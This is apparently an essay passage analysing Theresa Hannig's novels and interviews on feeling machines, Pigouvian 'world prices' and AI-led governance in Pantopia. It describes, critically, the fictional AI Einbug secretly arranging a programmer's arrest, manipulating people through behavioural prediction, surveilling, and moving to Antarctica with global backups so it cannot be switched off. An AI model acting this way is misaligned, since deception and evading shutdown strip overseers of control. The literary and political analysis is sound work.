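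Hannig points out to Schmeink that the Custos says only that he is not supposed to avenge insults, not that they don't bother him. She adds that the robots secretly consider themselves better than people, so "never equal" can also be a boast. The Custos has to obey Samson for the moment. When Samson stops holding the robots back at the end of the novel, they turn against him and the humans with implants, so their earlier politeness did not mean they were content.

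Schmeink concludes that the novels offer no simple solution and take no clear position for or against true AI. Readers are meant to work through the different positions themselves. He reads the ending the same way, because Lila favours none of the parties and leaves the future open by wiping all data.

Schmeink's reading describes the novel's debates well but its ending less convincingly. Humans can survive the loss of their data, but a Basileus consists largely of stored memories, so a wipe favours the humans. The reading also applies only to the novels, whereas Hannig takes a side in the interview.

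### Hannig's advice, and how anyone could follow it

Hannig's own view is that people are still far from building robots that are really persons, and should avoid doing so. Hannig says that AI can achieve great things without being able to feel, and that the earth already has a great many sensitive beings that are not human, namely animals, "und wir sind schrecklich zu ihnen" ("and we are terrible to them"). Hannig therefore hopes that no future AI will be able to suffer, because people would try everything possible on it.

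A robot that could describe its pain and hire a lawyer might be treated better than a pig, but its ability to complain wouldn't guarantee that. People have often mistreated other people who could complain, which is the point of the Shylock speech. Legal protection is no guarantee either. Germany has had animal protection in its constitution since 2002 and still has millions of pigs in industrial farms.

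Hannig thinks an AI would need individual rights if it became a person aware of itself, which is what Einbug demands in *Pantopia*. In the interview, Hannig called this a long way off. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but that doesn't mean they have become aware of anything. Hannig's two standards also leave a gap. A machine that could feel pain but had no idea of itself as a person would be wrong to build, yet once it existed it would have no claim to these rights, which would put it in the same position as the animals Hannig worries about.

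*Die Fehlleitung der KI-Diskussion* (2025), an article written from the standpoint of digital humanism, criticises the debate over whether AI should one day have the protections of an employee. It argues that the technology industry has worsened the exploitation of human workers and that humans should remain at the centre. This is a fair warning about priorities, but it does not count against Hannig's advice, because a company takes nothing away from its human staff by not building a machine that can suffer.

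Developers can follow the advice only if they can tell which machines would suffer, which is the harder problem. People can judge whether an animal suffers by its nerves, its behaviour and the evolutionary history it shares with humans. A computer has no such history, and a chatbot that has learned from human texts can complain convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Hannig noticed something similar in the epigraph to their novel, where a chat program answers that the purpose of living is "to live forever". They say one could attribute this opinion to the program or to the texts used to train it.

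Experts disagree on what is possible. In bpb's *APuZ 6–8/2018 kurz gefasst* (2018), the computer scientist Raúl Rojas calls robots with feelings unimaginable, while the philosopher Thea Dorn wants people to think such visions through anyway. The philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar says in Universität Halle's *Über Künstliche Intelligenz philosophieren* (2020) that there is no blanket answer to whether an AI can be conscious, and that people must first agree on what the words mean.

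Even in *Die Unvollkommenen*, there is little evidence that the Custos can suffer. The Homunkulus, a deformed Basileus who has left the network and lives with Anna, tells Lila that they can, and that their feelings are different from human ones but no less true. He remembers being human and has never been a Custos, so he too is judging from the outside.

Hannig warns against "really human-like" beings, but a human appearance is a poor guide to whether a machine can feel. A robot with a friendly face might feel nothing, and if machines can suffer at all, a program without a body might suffer unnoticed. It would be more useful to avoid deliberately copying whatever produces pain in animals, and to be careful with systems that show serious evidence of feeling. Some caution is reasonable because a mistake could affect many copies of the same program, but Hannig does not want to rule out all advanced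 AI, as unlimited caution would.

Hannig's advice also conflicts with what she says about jobs. If everything feasible and profitable gets done, somebody will build a feeling machine as soon as customers pay more for a companion that really loves them. Her advice can work only if that rule has exceptions. It has some, such as human cloning, which many countries prohibit. But a ban on feeling machines would be harder to enforce, because nobody has a test for pain in a machine comparable to the genetic test that can identify a cloned child.

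## Does Hannig think an AI should govern?

Hannig does not recommend government by AI in either of the two long interviews, with Schmeink and Breuer. But in *Pantopia* an AI founds a world republic and runs much of its economy, and Hannig calls the book a utopia.

Hannig told Breuer that the novel began with the question of how we could save the world without superheroes, using processes and strategies that already exist. If somebody said "Follow me" because only they knew what was going on, the result would be "in a way, a dictatorship". Hannig went back to the economics and political philosophy of their student days and set two conditions. Basic human rights were not negotiable, and there had to be a pure democracy. The remaining problem was how to get people to act with the whole world in mind without forcing them.

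### The price of a steak

Hannig found the answer in the market. People already try to get the most out of their choices, but Hannig thinks they do so short-sightedly. Hannig's example is a steak that costs $10. A diner who values it at $12 gets a good deal and buys it. But such purchases also lead to natural disasters and to shortages of food, water and clean air. The "world price" includes these harms, which the $10 price leaves out.

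Hannig puts no figure on the damage, so this example assumes $5. The world price is then $15, more than the steak is worth to the diner, who orders something else. Steak isn't banned, and a diner who values it at $20 can still buy one. At the old price, the first diner would have gained $2 while causing $5 of damage.

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that people should pay for the harm their business does to others. Many countries already tax carbon dioxide for this reason. Hannig's version is far more ambitious because it covers all the ecological and social damage every product causes.

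Hannig says the buyers themselves will suffer the damage, which is only partly right. The $5 is spread over billions of people, some of them not yet born, and the diner's own share is a tiny fraction of a cent. A selfish diner who knew this would still buy the steak for $10, so better information would change little without the tax. The system does involve some force because nobody can refuse the tax, even though diners can refuse the steak.

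It is still much gentler than the *Optimalwohlökonomie* of *Die Optimierer*, where people lose social points for eating meat and can end up losing the vote. A world price makes meat more expensive but doesn't take away anyone's rights. It affects poor people more than rich people, who can still afford steak. Pantopia's basic income reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Hannig explains all this to Breuer without mentioning AI. Breuer adds that a strong AI calculates the prices in the novel, then asks how the idea would work in transport. Hannig answers that private cars make little sense because they stand in the garage for 23 hours a day, and recommends sharing them. A parliament could promote car sharing or introduce a world price without help from Einbug.

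### What Einbug says about its own power

After the 2022 conference, FIfF (2023) printed a text by Hannig in its magazine under the title "Komm nach Pantopia – hier sind alle willkommen" ("Come to Pantopia – everyone is welcome here"). The text consists of the novel's prologue, which Einbug narrates, and a later chapter, so the arguments in it are a character's.

Einbug calls Pantopia's system "perfect capitalism" with complete transparency. It argues that the old capitalism failed because buyers and sellers did not know the full costs of what they traded. A loaf of bread costs more than seed, soil, water and work. Pesticides kill off species, fertiliser pollutes the groundwater, farm machines blow fine dust into the air and the supermarket covers the soil with concrete. Einbug says software can work out all these costs, which no individual could do.

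A discounter, for example, used to sell a T-shirt for €5 at a profit, because nobody charged for the environmental damage and the people who sewed, transported and sold it earned too little for a decent life. In Pantopia such a shirt costs at least €40. The discounter receives €5 and Pantopia takes €35 in tax, which it uses to restore natural resources and give the cotton pickers and seamstresses decent living conditions. Badly made shirts lose their price advantage, and manufacturers gradually change their methods. Sustainable products become cheaper, and Pantopia subsidises some of them.

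Einbug does not explain how it arrives at €35. Since taxes depend on the harm that products do, they bring in less money as production becomes less harmful, while the basic income still has to be paid.

According to Einbug, Pantopia has no world government or ruler. Einbug's task is to steer complex organisational processes and recommend what to do. It says the greatest crime there is to subjugate others, and that nobody may place themselves above their fellow members, "nicht einmal ich" ("not even I").

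This is too modest. Einbug says that the world economy is too complicated to calculate or control as a whole, but it has also written the programs that calculate the damage from each product at a particular time and place, which determines the product's tax. Setting taxes is one of a democratic parliament's most important powers, so an AI that sets the tax on every loaf and T-shirt is already governing to some extent.

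Before the tax can be calculated, somebody has to decide how much a species of beetle is worth and whether damage in a hundred years counts as much as damage today. Different answers can change the price enormously. If voters decided these questions and Einbug only did the arithmetic, it would be closer to the adviser it claims to be.

### From Kant to a world republic

Burdziej (2025), in *Utopische Verheissung oder dystopischer Alptraum?*, traces how Einbug arrives at its plan. Einbug reads Immanuel Kant, who derived morality from reason alone. If Kant is right, moral laws apply to every rational being, including a rational machine. Einbug concludes that it must act only on principles that could be laws for all rational beings. It also sees the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical application of Kant's ethics, and claims these rights for itself as well as for humans.

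Einbug does not consider humans evil. It compares them to well-written programs that make the best of what they have but lack resources and information. It therefore wants to change their circumstances.

Einbug also has a selfish motive. Jung-Gohlke (2022) explains in *Unterrichtsmaterialien Pantopia* that its main goal is to continue existing, which it hopes to do by creating a good future for all thinking beings. This motive helps explain Einbug's kindness but also makes that kindness less secure. Einbug needs people to supply electricity and repair its hardware, and 39 maintenance engineers live at its station in Antarctica. An AI that could repair itself would have less self-interest in looking after them.

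Pantopia has twelve principles. The republic does not make or sell weapons, and it protects the environment. Any rational being may join, provided they also join its financial system, which pays every member the basic income. Members call themselves *Archen*, from the Greek for "to rule", because they rule themselves. They have to take part in votes and elections, with local people deciding local questions and everybody deciding global ones. They can also inspect the whole administration.

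Any member can propose a law at any time, but software first checks whether the proposal is plausible, workable and consistent with the rest. This check could give whoever controls the software a veto. For example, if a member proposed that Einbug should no longer calculate the taxes, the software might reject this as unworkable, and then nobody could vote on it. An open administration would help people notice the problem, but they would also need a way to overrule the software.

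### Burdziej's benevolent dictator

Burdziej calls Einbug a benevolent dictator and compares Pantopia with two theories of the social contract. In Thomas Hobbes's theory, people give up part of their freedom to a powerful sovereign who keeps the peace. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, they remain free because they obey laws they have made together. Pantopia promises Rousseau's kind of freedom, but Burdziej fears that Einbug is powerful enough to dictate the common will instead of discovering it.

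Hannig had already invented benevolent dictators, the Basilei, for *Die Optimierer*. Hannig told Schmeink that the Basilei want only what is best for humanity and therefore rule people against their will, or at least without asking them. Einbug does ask people, and membership in Pantopia is voluntary. Burdziej quotes a passage with the promise that Pantopia is completely non-violent and that all people may choose the system they want to live in. Einbug also says that it protects Pantopia but is not its master.

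The plot makes these assurances harder to believe. Einbug calculates that people need a heroine to identify with, and secretly chooses Patricia, one of its two programmers. Her former boss Mikkel Seemann, whom she loves, betrays her to the police on Einbug's instructions. She spends ten days in prison while huge crowds demand her release. After supporters free her, she learns that Einbug planned both the arrest and the rescue, and calls the AI a devious heap of tin.

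That is a mild reaction. Kant also taught that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and Einbug does this to Patricia, who agreed to help found Pantopia but not to go to prison for it. The scheme also undermines Hannig's plan to save the world without superheroes, because the novel ends up with a heroine whom an AI has chosen for the public and an AI that can foresee almost everything. Jung-Gohlke quotes Schmeink's description of Einbug in a radio programme as a "god out of the machine", which is close to a superhero.

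Burdziej's other main concern is what happens to people who reject Pantopia. Near the end, Einbug says warlords and religious extremists will probably fight the new order with terror because it is in their nature. "Aber sie werden aussterben", it adds ("But they will die out"). Burdziej objects that the novel explains rejection only by an inborn tendency to violence, despite its claim elsewhere that nobody is born a criminal.

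The sentence is chilling, but it does not have to mean that Einbug will kill anyone, since a movement also dies out when it finds no new members. Burdziej also overlooks Angelika Beerbaum, who is neither a warlord nor an extremist but a police officer investigating Pantopia because she believes it is a terrorist organisation. At the end she still has doubts and wonders whether she belongs in the new world, and Einbug tells her not to be afraid.

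But Einbug then invites her to join, which is little help to someone who would rather keep her country. According to the prologue, Pantopia could succeed only if the states were dissolved. People cannot choose any system they like if states no longer exist. The early members join freely, but the last ones may have little choice.

Jung-Gohlke notes that tens of thousands of people die during the change because those in power resist Pantopia. Einbug regrets their deaths and predicts a good future for the rest of humanity. The rulers who used violence bear most of the blame, but Einbug still decided to provoke them, and the people who died had no say in whether the result was worth it.

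### Do people need an AI to save them?

Burdziej considers *Pantopia* a clear plea for technological solutionism, the belief that every social problem has a technical solution. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects that solutionists turn complicated political questions into engineering problems, treat symptoms instead of causes, and sometimes invent a problem to justify a new product.

Only part of this criticism fits the novel. Climate damage is a real problem, and taxing it addresses one of its causes. Einbug itself says that Pantopia depends on old ideas, namely money, capitalism, human rights and sustainability, which people only have to take seriously. But Einbug comes much closer to solutionism when it declares parliaments obsolete because the internet lets everybody vote directly. Voters would still have to study each bill, and a nurse on night shift may not have time to read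 one on fertiliser. People elect representatives partly to do this work for them.

Burdziej also finds the end of the prologue deeply dystopian. Einbug promises there to explain why a non-human AI was necessary to create Pantopia, which suggests to Burdziej that people cannot organise their own lives. In *Harmonious Coexistence Thanks to AI*, Bescansa approaches the novel through convivialism, a movement concerned with how people can live together well. Bescansa asks whether Pantopia is a utopia or a case of heteronomy, which means living under rules that come from outside. Bescansa also asks whether it gives up the hope that people can voluntarily restrain themselves for the common good, and who is responsible if humans and their AI can no longer be clearly separated.

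Hannig's remarks to Breuer contain a partial answer. The world price makes the considerate choice cheaper, so people can remain as selfish as they are now and still do less harm. But they would first have to vote for a T-shirt to cost €40, which takes some concern for other people. Hannig knows from the city council how hard it is to give up even a few parking spaces.

In the novel, Einbug gets around this difficulty mostly with money rather than calculations about bread. It makes a fortune on the stock market, sets up banks and a payment system, invites people to free holidays on a Greek island and offers them a basic income. By the time Patricia explains the project on television, Pantopia has 420 million members. So the AI is necessary to the plot chiefly because it has unlimited money and runs a brilliant campaign, and neither shows that people could not introduce a world price themselves.

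Some of the money comes from investments in arms manufacturers and companies that profit from disasters. In the chapter that FIfF printed, Patricia and her fellow programmer, Henry, have told Einbug to make these investments, and hidden code transfers rounding differences from the deals to their private accounts. Patricia feels like a war profiteer, but she has also bought two trouser suits and many shoes. Patricia and Henry want to cause a scandal that will get them fired, so that they can take Einbug with them.

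The Dresden audience that told Hannig "We've already done this" also had a more basic objection, that such a world is not possible. Hannig's explanation was that East Germans were tired of official utopias. This may account for the mood in the room, but it does not answer the objection. A better answer is that Pantopia works quite differently from East Germany, where planners set production targets and prices. Pantopia lets people produce and buy what they like and adds a tax. It is closer to East Germany in its certainty about the future, and people who had heard for decades that history was on the government's side had good reason to distrust another perfect plan.

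Hannig does not seem to share Einbug's certainty. They told Breuer that the world won't be utopian in the end. Two years before the novel appeared, they told Schmeink that capitalism had reached its final phase and that they hoped millions of people would soon take to the streets to demand a sustainable circular economy, in which materials are reused. Hannig was relying on citizens to bring about this change and did not mention an AI.

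### How much Einbug would have to know

For the world price of a shirt, Einbug needs a vast amount of data, including which field the cotton came from, how much water it used, what the seamstress earned and how the shirt reached the shop. Most of this information concerns companies, so collecting it need not conflict with Hannig's rejection of surveillance in any form. The shop can add the tax without knowing who buys the shirt, as it already does with value added tax. Some workers' pay would need protection, so companies could report wages without names.

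Pantopia collects far more than this. Members receive their basic income through its payment system, Pantopay, which shops also accept, so the system's operator could learn a great deal about what they buy. Removing their names would not be enough to protect them, as the card payment study in Jung-Gohlke's earlier teaching materials showed.

Einbug also watches people in other ways. It began as a program that analysed social media posts to predict share prices. In the chapter from the magazine, it buys 23,000 shares in a property company less than two minutes after a bomb explodes in Lagos. A week later the company wins a four-billion-dollar contract to rebuild the district. Seemann asks whether the program is listening in on terrorists or corrupt politicians. Later, Einbug talks to Angelika at a Pantopia centre in Munich and recognises that she works for an investigating authority.

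Jung-Gohlke observes that Einbug can predict people's reactions from patterns in their behaviour and use those predictions to influence them. The police in *Die Optimierer* also use such patterns, and Hannig presents that as a danger. Einbug has better intentions, but Hannig made no exception for well-meaning observers when talking to Schmeink. Breuer did not raise the subject. The contradiction would largely disappear if Einbug had data only on products and people could pay anonymously. It could still calculate the world price but would probably be much worse at planning a revolution.

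### Lem's story and the hope for a kind AI

Hannig speaks most directly about a superior AI in her interview with Schmeink, where she retells "Die lymphatersche Formel" ("Lymphater's Formula"), a short story by the Polish author Stanisław Lem. In the story, a scientist creates a being at a higher stage of evolution, realises what he has done and destroys it in terror. The being stays calm because it knows that its arrival is an evolutionary necessity and that someone will create it again.

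Hannig says the beautiful thing about this story is that it is true. Evolution had no plan and still produced humans, although they were rather unlikely. People are developing AI deliberately, so even if it takes centuries, an AI may one day be superior to them. Hannig says "Wir können nur hoffen" ("We can only hope") that it will then mean us well, or at least that we won't bother it.

The comparison with evolution shows that a superior AI may be possible, but not that it is inevitable, because people can decide to stop and evolution could not. Hannig says that humans control the development of AI, so it is odd that they can only hope for a good result. In the same interview, Hannig wants people to avoid building machines that can suffer. If they can make that choice, they can also refuse to build a machine they don't know how to control.

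In *Pantopia*, the AI Einbug becomes conscious because of a programming error. Jung-Gohlke reports that in a programme on the Austrian broadcaster ORF, Hannig attributed Einbug's benevolence to the positive training its programmers had given it. If so, people can influence an AI's character even if its consciousness arises by accident.

The novel offers only weak support for this. Patricia and Henry talk honestly with Einbug and protect it from their employer, but they built it to make money and later had it invest in weapons. It learns its ethics mainly from books, which contain arguments for cruelty as well as for human rights. An AI might also understand Kant's argument perfectly and still act badly, just as a person can understand it and still cheat on their taxes.

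Patricia has the same worry when she first hears the plan. She thinks Einbug has become a crazed dictator and wants to switch it off. Henry disagrees, and Patricia gives in after a private conversation with Einbug, although she is still afraid. Einbug then moves to Antarctica, partly because an international treaty protects the continent from attack, and stores backups around the world. The members can now vote on almost anything, but they would have great difficulty removing Einbug if it changed its mind about them. The epilogue, set a hundred years later, is a happy ending, but it depends on Einbug's own decision to accept that its consciousness is fading because nobody needs it any more.
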